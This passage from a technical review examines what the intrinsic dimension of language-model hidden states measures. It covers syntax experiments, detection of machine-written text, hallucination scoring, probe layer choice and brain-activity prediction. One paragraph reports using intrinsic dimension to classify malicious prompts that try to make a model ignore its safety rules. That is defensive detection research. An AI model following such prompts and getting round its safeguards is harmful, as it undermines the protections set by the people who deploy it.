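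For centre-embedding, the difference disappeared after the peak, and in four models it reversed, so that the right-branching sentences had the higher ID. Baroni and colleagues point out that they measured the ID at the end of each sentence, and only the right-branching sentences end inside a nested clause. To test whether this mattered, they compared the centre-embedded sentences with ones like "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters", which also end outside a nested clause. These had a lower ID than the centre-embedded sentences, with no reversal after the peak. This supports the explanation, but the new sentences end in a noun and the centre-embedded ones in a verb, so the comparison doesn't control for the final word.

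The main pairs are better matched. Coordinated and subordinated partners have the same length and final verb, and differ only in their three conjunctions. Right-branching and centre-embedded partners contain exactly the same words and have the same last two. The two sets in each pair therefore have the same number of possible word combinations, so variety in wording can't explain the differences in dimension. The ambiguity pairs are weaker evidence. Partners share a relative clause and an ending, but their noun phrases can differ, so a difference in noun variety could produce a gap this small.

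Even after matching, the more complex sentences had a higher average surprisal in every model and every set. In Llama, it rose from 5.39 to 5.65 per token for subordination, from 7.74 to 7.98 for centre-embedding and from 6.07 to 6.11 for ambiguity. The higher ID could therefore reflect poorer prediction instead of structure. The reversal after the peak is evidence against this, because the right-branching sentences then have the higher ID despite their lower surprisal. However, the surprisal is an average over the whole sentence, while the ID describes only the last token.

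### Similarity and layer pruning

Baroni and colleagues also used information imbalance to measure how well the neighbours of a sentence predict the neighbours of its partner. As a check, they found that the imbalance was close to 0 between active and passive versions of a sentence and close to 1 between unrelated sentences. It was mostly below 0.1 between coordinated and subordinated sentences, so the models represent these partners very similarly. But from just before the peak onward, the subordinated sentences predicted the coordinated ones better than the reverse in five of the six models. This makes sense if a subordinated sentence contains nearly all the information in its partner and also specifies what the blacksmith is babbling. The centre-embedded and right-branching sentences, which describe the same event, did not show this asymmetry.

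The asymmetry doesn't independently confirm the ID result, because both measures detect the same extra variation in the same hidden states. If one cloud has all the variation of another plus some of its own, it has a higher dimension, and its neighbours predict the other cloud's neighbours better than the reverse.

Baroni and colleagues used layer pruning to test the models' behaviour. They removed one layer at a time, passing the previous layer's output directly to the next, and counted how often the most likely next token stayed the same. Removing a layer tended to change the prediction more often after subordinated sentences than after coordinated ones. In four models, the number of unchanged predictions dropped clearly when the removed layer was within the ID peak. In Qwen, the drop came just after the peak, and in Gemma, it was larger for coordination. The other two contrasts made no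 visible difference.

When a model gives several next tokens similar probabilities, a small change can alter its top choice, so counting changed choices could exaggerate the effect. Baroni and colleagues got similar results when they compared the full probability distributions, so this is less of a concern. The experiment is good evidence that layers in the peak matter for nested sentences in most of these models, but it doesn't show that the layers' intrinsic dimension matters.

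### Sentences with a set number of independent choices

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, directly changed the number of word combinations. They wrote a template for 17-word sentences in which one person does something to an animal and then to another person. Each variable position, such as nationality, colour or occupation, has its own list of 50 words. They count 12 such positions, but the printed template has 13.

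A sentence involves 12 choices when every word is chosen independently. Lee and colleagues tied neighbouring positions together in groups of two, three or four, which leaves six, four or three choices. In groups of three, for example, "strong Thai doctor" and "calm French teacher" can occur but "strong French doctor" cannot. The number of possible sentences falls from about 2 × 10²⁰ with 12 choices to 125,000 with three, but each word's frequency stays the same.

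They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and seven Pythia models, using TwoNN for the ID and the number of directions that hold 99 per cent of the variance for the linear dimension. Both were higher with more independent choices in every layer of the fully trained Pythia models whose curves they describe in detail. But the estimated ID doesn't equal the number of choices, and going from three choices to 12 raised it by about 25 rather than 9. There is no reason to expect a match, because each choice is among 50 words, and 50 points can spread over as many as 49 directions rather than lying along one.

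Shuffling the words within each sentence reduced the ID to a narrow, low range but raised the linear dimension. The gap in ID between ordinary and shuffled sentences was close to zero for five-word sentences and grew with length, as expected if the gap comes from combining words over a whole sentence.

Early in training, more choices gave a higher ID in both shuffled and ordinary sentences. From about step 1,000, this difference became small in shuffled sentences but remained in ordinary ones. The models' scores on language and reasoning tests began to rise sharply at about the same time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the linear dimension reflects the form of the text and the ID reflects its meaning.

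Part of their evidence comes from compressing each dataset with gzip, a program that shortens files by exploiting repeated strings. In models with at least 410 million parameters, the rank correlation between compressed size and average linear dimension was between 0.86 and 1, while the correlation with ID was between −0.36 and 0.05. These correlations cover four ordinary and four shuffled datasets. Within the ordinary ones, more word choices raise both the ID and the compressed size. The overall correlation with ID is low because shuffling makes the compressed files larger but lowers the ID. This low correlation doesn't show that ID is unrelated to variety in wording, since in these datasets sentences with more possible wordings also have more possible meanings.

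Shuffling also changes the final words, which could affect the size of the collapse. The ordinary sentences always end in one of 50 occupations, but a shuffled sentence can end in any of its words, including "the". Comparisons among ordinary sentences don't have this problem, because their final words are equally varied whatever the number of choices.

ID and linear dimension respond in opposite ways to shuffling, which bears on Schulte and Rügamer's suggestion that an ID profile shows how variance is distributed over linear directions. If ID measured only linear spread, the two should rise and fall together. But the 99 per cent threshold used for linear dimension counts many directions with little variance, which would barely affect entropy, the measure Schulte and Rügamer used. Lee and colleagues also computed the participation ratio, which gives these directions less weight, but chose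 not to interpret it because it was lower than the ID. A lower value isn't necessarily an error, so the participation ratio might have been the fairer comparison.

The linear dimension also depends heavily on the width of the model, even when the sentences are the same, which is another drawback in a measure of text. In the Pythia models, on sentences with 12 choices, it rose by about 0.46 for every coordinate added to the hidden state, while the ID rose by about 0.002.

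### The tokens of a single text

Within a single text, shuffling instead raises ID. Viswanathan and colleagues cut a 1,024-token text into four blocks and rearranged them, then repeated this with progressively smaller blocks, down to single tokens. The peak in within-prompt ID rose as the order became more random. Every version contained the same tokens, so variety of vocabulary did not cause the rise.

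In another experiment, they kept the word order and replaced between 10 and 100 per cent of the words with random ones. The average ID rose with the proportion replaced. Even 10 per cent made a measurable difference, and the increase typically levelled off once around 40 to 60 per cent of the words had been replaced. This test is harder to interpret because random replacements can also make the vocabulary more varied.

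Texts that a model predicts poorly tend to have a higher within-prompt ID. Across the 2,244 texts, prediction difficulty and ID were positively correlated from the early layers onwards in all four models. In OPT 6.7B, the rank correlation was 0.69 with TwoNN and 0.73 at a larger neighbourhood scale.

Viswanathan and colleagues explain this through the model's final step. The conversion of hidden states into scores for the vocabulary is linear and hardly changes the ID. They then consider an idealised set of predictions that covers evenly every way of dividing the probability among n words. This set has n − 1 dimensions, and its average entropy, which is the surprisal the model itself expects, is

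1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n − 0.42.

This gives an entropy of 1.93 for ten words and 4.19 for a hundred, so entropy rises with the number of dimensions. In Llama, the measured correlation between the logarithm of the scores' ID and entropy was 0.6.

But real predictions don't have to behave like the idealised set. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the estimated ID unchanged but makes the predictions much more certain. Pedashenko and colleagues similarly argue that ID depends only on where the hidden states lie relative to each other, while entropy also depends on where they lie relative to the vocabulary. In their data, the correlation between ID and the model's loss almost vanished once they controlled for text length.

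Differences in length can't explain the positive correlation that Viswanathan and colleagues found, because all their texts have 1,024 tokens. The two studies used different estimators, models and texts, and any of these could explain the conflict. Repetition may also contribute to the correlation, because a repetitive text is easy to predict and its tokens have similar hidden states, which could lower the ID. Pedashenko and colleagues found a lower ID in texts with more repetition and less varied vocabulary, but only weak links between ID and syntax.

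### Why the two clouds can disagree

Shuffling lowers the ID across texts but raises it within a single text. These results can be reconciled by supposing that a token's hidden state is the sum of a part that depends on the word and a part that depends on the context. Among many sentences that end in the same word, only the context part differs. In ordinary sentences, it can vary with the subject, verb, topic and much else. When the words are in random order, the model can extract less from them, so the context part varies in fewer ways and the ID across texts falls.

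The tokens of one coherent text, by contrast, share a topic, a style and often the same names, which makes their hidden states vary together. Shuffling weakens these connections, so the states vary more independently and the within-prompt ID rises. The same loss of usable context can therefore reduce variation between texts and increase it within a text. This interpretation fits both results, but these studies don't test it.

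The relationship with surprisal is also less stable across texts. Viswanathan and colleagues list three across-prompt correlations from earlier work for comparison with their own results. Across datasets in OPT 6.7B, the correlation was 0.13 when the dimension was estimated with TwoNN and 0.51 with another estimator. Across several models and corpora, it was −0.46, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

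### Human, machine-written and malicious text

In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023), Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues proposed using within-prompt ID to recognise machine-written text. They passed each text through the encoder RoBERTa and estimated the ID of its token vectors with the persistent homology dimension. This estimator joins the vectors into a tree with the shortest possible total length. For n points in d dimensions, the length grows in proportion to n^(1 − 1/d), so d can be calculated from how fast the length grows as points are added.

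Human-written English had an ID of about 9 to 10, and text from GPT-2, OPT and GPT-3.5 was about 1.5 lower. This difference has only a small effect on how fast the tree grows. Doubling the number of tokens makes the tree about 85 per cent longer if d is 9 and 82 per cent longer if d is 7.5. With the threshold set to misclassify 1 per cent of human texts, the detector caught 25 per cent of the GPT-2 texts, 28 per cent of the OPT texts and 40 per cent of the GPT-3.5 texts. It still did better than most of the detectors it was compared with.

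The difference doesn't identify machine authorship as such, because Tulchinskii and colleagues found that a model set to choose its words more randomly produces text with a higher ID than human writing. Strings of random tokens had the highest ID of all, and a single repeated token had the lowest. The typical ID of human writing also varies with language. Tulchinskii and colleagues found about 7 for Chinese and Japanese, and *Counter Turing Test (CT^2)* (2024) reports 6 to 7 for Hindi.

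Later work weakens the case for a general detector. Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, describe the method as robust to changes of topic but relatively modest in accuracy. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024) warns that the gap was found with older models and may not hold for newer ones. Pedashenko and colleagues state that it shrinks with newer models.

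ID may also depend on genre. Tulchinskii and colleagues found similar values for Wikipedia articles, fiction and answers to questions, but Pedashenko and colleagues found averages from about 7.5 for scientific writing to 10.5 for fiction and opinion. That range is twice the original gap between human and machine text. Medical papers had the lowest values of all, so ID doesn't measure how difficult a text is for a human reader. But among 189 texts rewritten at three reading levels, the average rose from 9.5 for the elementary versions to 12.5 for the advanced ones.

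Viswanathan and colleagues applied the idea to malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. A linear classifier that used only the ID at each layer correctly classified 90 to 94 per cent of prompts in three datasets, compared with 52 to 80 per cent for two models built to filter unsafe content. But in one dataset the harmless examples came from the Pile and the attacks from a separate collection, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the sources apart.

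### Structure, difficulty or variety

Across-prompt ID does not measure difficulty. Random word order makes text harder to predict, yet it lowers the ID. Variety in the sample has a strong effect, but it can't fully explain the ID, because subordinated sentences have a higher ID than coordinated ones with the same choice of words.

The results best fit the view that across-prompt ID reflects the number of features of the preceding text that both vary between samples and affect the last token's hidden state. Structure raises the ID when it gives the model more to represent at that position. Variety raises it because a feature that is the same in every text adds no dimension. On this account, a deeply nested sentence has no fixed ID, and 10,000 near-copies of it could have a very low one. The evidence that structure raises the ID is narrower, since it rests mainly on one contrast in template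 sentences, where surprisal also rises. Comparing pairs of sentences with equal surprisal but different nesting would be a stronger test.

Within-prompt ID is closer to a measure of disorder than of complexity. It rises when the words are more varied and when their order is less coherent, and in long texts it often rises with surprisal. Good fiction and random tokens can both produce a high value, so a high value doesn't show that a text has richer structure.

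## Can the dimension tell a good model or a correct answer from a bad one?

An estimated ID could be useful, even without agreement on what it measures, if it identified better models or wrong answers. Ranking models requires one estimate per model, usually computed from thousands of texts, while checking answers requires an estimate for each of a single model's answers. The evidence is weak for ranking models and contradictory for checking answers. ID profiles have worked better for choosing which layer a trained probe should use.

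### Peak height, peak onset and surprisal

Cheng and colleagues compared the ID profiles of their five models with how well the models predict text. For each combination of model and corpus, they took the average surprisal, the highest ID in any layer, and the relative depth at which the ID peak begins. Lower surprisal, which means better prediction, went with a higher peak (rank correlation with surprisal −0.46, p = 0.09) and an earlier onset (0.65, p = 0.01). They suggest that a model completes its first full analysis of the input at the peak, so an early peak leaves more layers for refining the prediction.

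These p-values treat the 15 combinations as independent, but there are only five models. The corpus hardly affects where the peak begins, so each model's three onsets are nearly identical. If each model counted once, even a perfect match between the two rankings would have a p-value of 0.017, because 2 of the 120 possible orderings are that extreme. A correlation of 0.7, slightly above the reported value, would arise by chance 23 per cent of the time. In four of the models, the peak also begins at about the same layer, so their order depends on small differences. The fifth, OPT, has a much later peak and is the oldest.

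The result for height may also reflect differences between corpora rather than between models. Every model had its lowest IDs on the corpus of lower-cased novels. If the models also predict those novels worst, that would produce a negative correlation even if all five models were equally good. Pythia may also have an advantage on the Pile, another of the three corpora, because it was trained on that text.

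Average surprisal per token is also hard to compare between models because they split text differently. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and Mistral has one of 32,000, so Llama 3 usually splits a text into fewer tokens. If two models have the same total surprisal of 60 on a passage, the one that splits it into 20 tokens averages 3.0 per token and the one that splits it into 24 averages 2.5.

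Peak height and onset can also conflict as indicators of model quality. A higher peak and an earlier onset should both indicate a better model, but OPT has one of the two highest peaks and the latest onset. Cheng and colleagues suggest that ID profiles could serve as proxies for model quality, but testing this would require many more models, with surprisal measured per character or per word.

### Final-layer dimension and accuracy

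*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* correlates the estimated ID of the last layer's feed-forward output with each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In six Llama models, the correlation was negative on all nine datasets, so a lower ID went with higher accuracy. It ranged from −0.02 on humanities questions to −0.72 on the sentiment of film reviews.

With only six models, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and none of these is. The three strongest, between −0.67 and −0.72, also depend heavily on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had the highest accuracy and the lowest ID of the six on those datasets. Recalculating them from the published values without this model weakens them to between −0.41 and −0.46.

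The researchers then included every model that did better than guessing, and the correlations ranged from −0.81 to 0.25. On two sets of film reviews and one set of causal questions, the correlation stayed between −0.66 and −0.81. The researchers write that it disappears in this larger group, which is a fair description of the other six datasets. They call the final-layer ID a "very weak" proxy for how well a model generalises.

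On COPA, a test in which the model chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects, GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B Instruct had the same final-layer ID, 15.41. But GPT-2 answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, which is no better than guessing, while Llama answered 85 per cent correctly. Mistral 7B had a higher ID, 27.67, and answered 80 per cent correctly.

The shape of the profile may be more informative than its last value. The researchers used each model's final matrix to convert the hidden state at every layer into scores for the possible answers, which shows how accurate the model would be if it stopped at that layer. The ID of the feed-forward outputs had a hump only when a model did clearly better than guessing, and accuracy often rose sharply just after the peak. A hump could therefore be a sign that a model can do a task at all, and finding one requires no answer key. But the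 pattern was different for arithmetic questions without answer options, where accuracy in the larger Pythia models began to rise at a low point in the ID of the residual stream.

Adding more worked examples to the prompt lowered the final-layer ID and usually raised accuracy, which fits the negative correlation in the Llama models. However, Doimo and colleagues found that five examples raised the ID peak in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B. Even within one model, adding examples can raise or lower the ID depending on the layer.

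### Scoring single answers

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) proposed detecting them with the local ID, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate at a single point, before averaging.

They had Llama 2 models answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and took the hidden state of each answer's last token. They computed each answer's local ID from its 500 nearest neighbours among the other answers, and treated a high value as a sign that the answer was wrong. They used the layer just after the one with the highest total local ID, because detection tended to work best one or two layers after the peak. A refined version repeats the estimate with different numbers of neighbours and extrapolates to a neighbourhood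 of zero size, which is meant to correct for curvature and uneven density.

Yin and colleagues reason that true answers resemble well-structured human text, while a false answer mixes two distributions by joining a human question to something the model invented. This explanation is incomplete, because a true answer also joins a human question to text the model wrote. To test whether mixing raises local ID, Yin and colleagues gave the model the first half of a correct answer and let it write the rest. The mixed answers usually had a higher local ID than either the human or the model answers, but the test included only a few examples.

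Detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The refined local ID averaged 0.746 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.764 for the 13-billion-parameter one. The best of the other methods, semantic entropy, scored 0.694 and 0.736. It samples ten answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave only 0.540 and 0.576.

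It is doubtful that the score reflects a local dimension. With 2,000 answers, 500 neighbours are a quarter of the dataset, and detection kept improving as the number of neighbours approached the size of the dataset. With that many neighbours, the estimate depends mostly on how far an answer lies from all the others. Suppose many points fill a flat disc of radius 1. If all of them are used as neighbours, the estimate is 2 at the centre of the disc but 10.5 at an isolated point 10 units from the centre, because all the distances from there are similar. Wrong answers may therefore score high because their hidden states are unusual, not because they vary in more directions.

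### A retest on newer models

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested local ID on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct and found that it did little better than guessing. The table gives the average AUROC of four methods in both studies. The first two columns come from Yin and colleagues, who used four datasets, and the last two from Wang and colleagues, who used five. Predictive entropy measures uncertainty from the probabilities of the sampled answers.

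| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local ID | 0.746 | 0.764 | 0.530 | 0.558 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.694 | 0.736 | 0.531 | 0.656 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.582 | 0.674 |
| Trained probe | 0.614 | 0.618 | 0.725 | 0.853 |

The choice of datasets doesn't explain the drop. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that both studies used, local ID scored 0.771 and 0.775 in the Llama 2 models but 0.499 and 0.497 in the newer ones.

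Part of the drop may come from how the studies decided which answers were correct. Yin and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Wang and colleagues accepted exact matches and had a language model judge the rest. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with a language model judge on 200 answers, chosen to include cases where the two disagreed. ROUGE agreed with human raters far less often. Simple measures of answer length also detected errors about as well as complex methods.

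The same study tested effective rank, a linear measure of dimension. Its average AUROC was 0.765 in both Llama 3.1 and Mistral with ROUGE labels, but fell to 0.638 in Llama and 0.611 in Mistral with a language model as judge. The study didn't test local ID, so it's unknown how much the same change in labels would affect Yin and colleagues' scores. Yin and colleagues report that their results held under other definitions of a correct answer.

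The newer Llama model also tended to keep writing after it had answered. Asked whether two people had the same nationality, it began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes". In such cases the last token is a poor place to look for the answer. But extra text can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral usually stopped after one sentence and local ID still scored only 0.558 on it. Until someone runs both versions of the test on the same models with the same labels, the failure on newer models is stronger evidence than the original success, because the labels in the newer test are probably closer to human judgement.

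### Choosing a layer for a probe

Wang and colleagues used ID to choose the layer for their probes, small neural networks trained to recognise wrong answers. The probes worked best in the middle layers, but the best layer varied with the model and the dataset. They computed an across-prompt ID profile with TwoNN and chose the layer at the first peak, skipping that peak if the estimate then climbed steadily to a higher value over the next seven layers.

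For the two newer models, the table's last row gives the scores of probes at the layers chosen this way. Choosing the layer with the highest ID instead gave 0.684 and 0.807, because on some datasets the highest value came very late in the network. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the later one surface detail. Osman and colleagues' work on final words gives another reason to distrust late peaks, since a change in which texts count as neighbours can create one.

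The ID rule has a modest advantage over ordinary methods. Training a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out answers gave 0.725 and 0.846, almost the same as the ID rule. The rule was better at detecting errors in summaries, with 0.608 and 0.771 compared with 0.591 and 0.712. Computing the ID for all 32 layers of the Llama model took about 10 seconds, compared with about 30 for the layer-by-layer method. Both methods need labelled answers to train the probe, so the ID rule doesn't remove the main burden.

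Another of their experiments suggests why ID is a poor detector by itself. When they took the hidden state at the end of the first sentence instead of the end of the whole text, the probes became much more accurate, but the ID at the chosen layers hardly changed. Correct and wrong answers did separate more clearly. On one dataset, a separation score with a maximum of 1 rose from 0.01 to 0.26. ID can miss this change because a set of hidden states can have the same dimension whether the correct and wrong answers are mixed together or far apart.

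### Steps of a reasoning process

A long solution gives a detector more information than a short answer, because the hidden states trace a path as the model writes. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* reports a fall in ID in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, based on such paths pooled over many school mathematics problems.

This result describes how the model processes mathematics in general. It comes from a single cloud of states from every solution, so it can't show whether a particular solution is correct. A state's nearest neighbours may be other steps of the same solution, so the estimate could partly reflect how smoothly the model moves from one token to the next.

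A direct test would collect correct and wrong solutions to the same problems, match them for length, and compare the ID of the two groups. The difference would be useful for checking an answer only if it also appeared in single solutions, and these would have to be long because within-prompt estimates are unreliable for short texts.

### Whether any of these measures is usable

A useful detector should add information to the model's own uncertainty or to a trained probe. Both studies of local ID compare the methods separately, which shows which is best alone but not whether combining them helps. Even if local ID scores modestly alone, it could be useful if it catches errors that the other methods miss. Testing a combined detector would show whether it does. That detector should also include answer length, because length does well alone.

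The strongest point in favour of local ID is that it carries over to new tasks, at least within one model. When Yin and colleagues took the neighbours from a different dataset than the answers being scored, AUROC stayed between 0.724 and 0.765 for every combination. A fixed threshold is less likely to carry over. In a separate comparison, the refined estimate was 8.7 for true answers and 12.0 for false ones on TriviaQA, but 14.0 and 16.1 on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. A threshold set between the two TriviaQA values would mark most true CoQA answers as false. In the retest, the method failed to carry over to new models.

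Whether a high ID is a good or bad sign also depends on what is being compared. Correct answers had a lower local ID than wrong ones in the Llama 2 models, and *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same direction for generated images. But when Yin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, its average ID rose along with its accuracy, and on TriviaQA both dipped at the same two points in training. They suggest using a high ID to choose the best checkpoint. Both findings can hold if training raises the ID of all answers but wrong answers still have a higher ID than correct ones, so anyone using the measure has to know which comparison they are making. Results on prediction also differ in direction. A high ID peak went with good prediction in Cheng and colleagues' five models, while a high within-prompt ID went with poor prediction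 in Viswanathan and colleagues' study.

Every version of the measure needs data beyond a single short answer. A model's ID profile requires a large sample of texts. Local ID can score one answer, but only by comparing it with stored answers from the same model and layer. Yin and colleagues needed about 200 neighbours to match the best entropy method. The estimates ranged from 6 to 30 depending on the number of neighbours and the size of the reference set, so scores from different sets aren't comparable.

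Using more neighbours would do little to make the scores more reliable. With 500, the standard formula gives a random error of about 4.5 per cent, or 0.5 for an estimate of 12, which is small compared with the average gap of 3.3 between true and false TriviaQA answers. Most detection errors must therefore occur because some correct answers really do have a high local ID and some wrong answers a low one.

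## Is the link between dimension and abstraction causal?

The evidence linking high ID to abstraction in language models is mostly a similarity between two curves across layers, one showing estimated ID and the other a measure such as probe accuracy. A typical model in these studies has only 32 layers, and they provide far fewer than 32 independent observations, because each layer adds to the vector it receives and so resembles its neighbours. Two unrelated bell curves with a standard deviation of six layers, peaking at layers 13 and 17, have a correlation of about 0.7 across 32 layers.

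If the link is real, it could have several explanations. High dimension may make abstraction possible, or abstraction may raise the dimension, because a layer that represents more features of a text varies in more ways. Training may also produce both for separate reasons. To tell these apart, researchers have to change one and see whether the other changes too. Cheng and colleagues call for such work, and suggest removing layers and constraining the dimension of particular layers. Baroni and colleagues later removed single layers, but this takes away everything a layer does, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

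### Predicting brain activity from hidden states

Several studies measure how abstract a language model's hidden states are by how well they predict human brain activity. The predictions come from an encoding model, which is a regression from hidden states to brain activity. In a typical experiment, a person listens to stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, and the language model processes the same words. Researchers match the hidden states to the scanner's slower rate and allow for the delay in blood flow. They then fit a linear regression for each voxel and test it on new stories. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity, and it is usually highest for the middle layers.

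Cheng and Antonello used brain recordings from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. Layers with a higher ID predicted brain activity better, with correlations across layers of 0.85 to 0.96 in three OPT models and Pythia 6.9B. The linear dimension at the 99 per cent threshold correlated about as strongly, at 0.86 to 0.96, so the result isn't specific to ID. The participation ratio also correlated strongly in the OPT models but not in Pythia, where the correlation was −0.05.

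They also followed Pythia through nine training checkpoints. ID and brain prediction rose together, with a correlation of 0.94, and both peaks moved during training before settling at layer 13. Since the architecture stayed the same, these changes can't simply be an effect of a layer's position. But almost anything that grows during training would correlate with brain prediction this way, even if it affected neither brain prediction nor ID. The result fits all three causal explanations.

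*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* extends the comparison to six language models and three speech models, and adds recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people. The layer with the highest ID was within two layers of the layer that best predicted brain activity in 17 of 18 comparisons, and four layers away in the other.

The study also tests whether next-word prediction explains the match better. In a regression of the fMRI scores on ID and each layer's surprisal, a rise of one standard deviation in ID went with a rise of 0.63 standard deviations in brain prediction, and surprisal had almost no effect. With the electrode data, the effects were 0.97 for ID and 0.26 for surprisal. The test favours ID, however, because surprisal in the language models falls steadily from the first layer to the last, while brain prediction rises and then falls. A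 linear effect of surprisal can't fit that shape, and any quantity that peaks in the middle layers would have an advantage.

Differences between brain areas are better evidence that the match between a layer's intrinsic dimension (ID) and how well it predicts brain activity isn't automatic. In OPT 1.3B, the two matched closely in the frontal and temporal areas that process language, but not near the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound. The high-ID layers therefore seem to contain something that matters in language areas, but that could be their content rather than their dimension.

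### Fine-tuning a speech model on brain recordings

The same study includes an intervention on WavLM-base-plus, a 12-layer speech model in which ID and brain prediction had no significant correlation. The researchers fine-tuned the model through its ninth layer to predict fMRI responses, separately for each of three people. Brain prediction improved, and both semantic content and ID rose. They measured semantic content by how well a linear regression on the hidden states could recover a standard vector for the meaning of the word being spoken.

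The experiment shows that one kind of training can raise both semantic content and ID. It can't show that a higher ID improves anything, because the researchers changed the training goal, not the ID. They go further and argue that a closer match to the brain requires richer semantic content, which in turn raises the ID.

One of their controls counts against that last step. When they fine-tuned the same layer to match Llama 3 8B's representations of the same input, brain prediction and semantic content improved but the ID did not rise. More semantic content is therefore not enough to raise the ID, at least in this model. The extra dimensions after brain training may come from something else in the recordings, possibly including noise. Fine-tuning on brain responses to the wrong stories would help check this, because it would keep the noise but break the match between the recordings and the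 speech.

The measurements also have limits. The word vectors ignore context. A speech model must abstract from sound to reach word meaning, but a text model starts with the words, and Cheng and colleagues classify word recognition as surface information. The ID estimates for WavLM's later layers use only the two nearest neighbours, where noise has the most influence. Doubling the neighbourhood scale moved the original model's peak from layer 9 to layer 6.

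A further experiment tested whether high dimension alone is enough to predict brain activity. The researchers gave each word a random vector and passed it through fixed random functions with between 128 and 2,048 outputs. Predictions improved as the ID of these features rose, but levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04, while the best layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1 with a lower ID. High dimension without learned content therefore predicts brain activity poorly. The paper also calls high ID necessary, but this experiment can't establish that, because none of the random features combines low dimension with real linguistic content. The researchers regard high ID as a symptom of learning rich features, not as the reason those features predict brain activity.

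### Captions and visual areas

In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, the layers that best predict brain activity come slightly after the ID peak. If high dimension itself helped, the best layers should be at the peak. Eight people looked at 906 photographs in a scanner without seeing any text. Language models processed written descriptions of the photographs, and regressions on the models' hidden states predicted activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies or places.

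The two best models were text embedders, which developers train to represent the meaning of whole texts. Prediction was highest in layers 26 to 29 of Qwen3 Embedding and layers 31 to 35 of KaLM Embedding, just after the last phase of high ID in each. This fits the idea that abstract information appears while the ID is high and becomes better organised as it falls. But this only compares how ID and prediction vary across layers, without intervening on either.

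The best-matching layer also depended on the brain area. When the researchers compared which images were similar to each other in the model and in the brain, KaLM Embedding matched the face and body areas best between layers 24 and 34, but the place areas best at layer 46. A single ID profile can't explain both results, so the content of the layers must matter.

The cloud contained six descriptions of every photograph, so at small neighbourhood scales the ID estimate may mostly reflect differences in wording between descriptions of the same image.

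### Penalties that change the geometry

A more direct approach is to add a penalty on the shape of the representations during training. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, did this while fine-tuning three encoder models, BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT. Their penalty acts on isotropy, which is how evenly the variance is spread over all directions:

L = L_task + λ(1 − I).

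Here L_task is the ordinary training loss, and I is a score that is 1 when every direction has equal variance and 0 when all the variance is in one direction. A positive λ spreads the variance out, and a negative λ concentrates it.

The TwoNN estimate rose when the penalty's λ was positive and fell when it was negative. This supports Schulte and Rügamer's suggestion that estimated ID partly reflects how variance is distributed over linear directions, because the estimate changed when the penalty altered that distribution.

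Task scores moved in the opposite direction. With a negative λ, the models scored higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 combinations of model and task, lower in five and the same in one. The median gain was only 0.3 points, and tuning λ and one other setting gave the penalised models more chances at a good score. The trend across values of λ is more convincing, as spreading the variance tended to lower scores, most clearly on answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and rating sentence similarity.

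Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that dimension matters, and it suggests that low dimension helps. But the penalty covered all the layers at once, so the study offers little evidence about a peak in the middle layers. Concentrating the variance may also help points with the same label to cluster, and Rudman and Eickhoff cite Mickus and colleagues (2024), who argue that isotropy and clustering are incompatible. The clustering could then explain the better scores without any separate effect of dimension. Rudman and Eickhoff also caution that fine-tuning may involve too few training steps to settle whether isotropy is harmful in general.

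Ordinary training also changes the dimension. *Less is More* reports that supervised training on a task markedly lowers the average local ID of token vectors, and that overfitting can raise it. In Doimo and colleagues' study, by contrast, fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions raised the across-prompt peak. These results don't separate the effect of abstraction from the other effects of training.

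Penalties can also have opposite effects on different tasks. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) studies a language model that receives extra vectors, called latents, from a second network. The researchers added a penalty to keep the latents from becoming redundant. Stronger penalties made the model worse at predicting general text, but on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a strong penalty restored a steady gain in accuracy from adding more latents. More varied latents can thus help with reasoning and hurt prediction, although this experiment changed the latents and not the ID profile of an ordinary model.

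Some penalties fail to change the geometry. Rudman and Eickhoff tested an older penalty that lowers the average cosine similarity between vectors, and found that it shifted the vectors' mean but left isotropy close to zero. *Force without transmission* (2026) starts from small language models in which the rank of the last block, a linear measure of dimension, has collapsed to below 1.5. No loss applied to the representation reversed the collapse. Anyone who uses a penalty to test the role of dimension therefore has to measure the dimension afterwards.

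### Which directions matter

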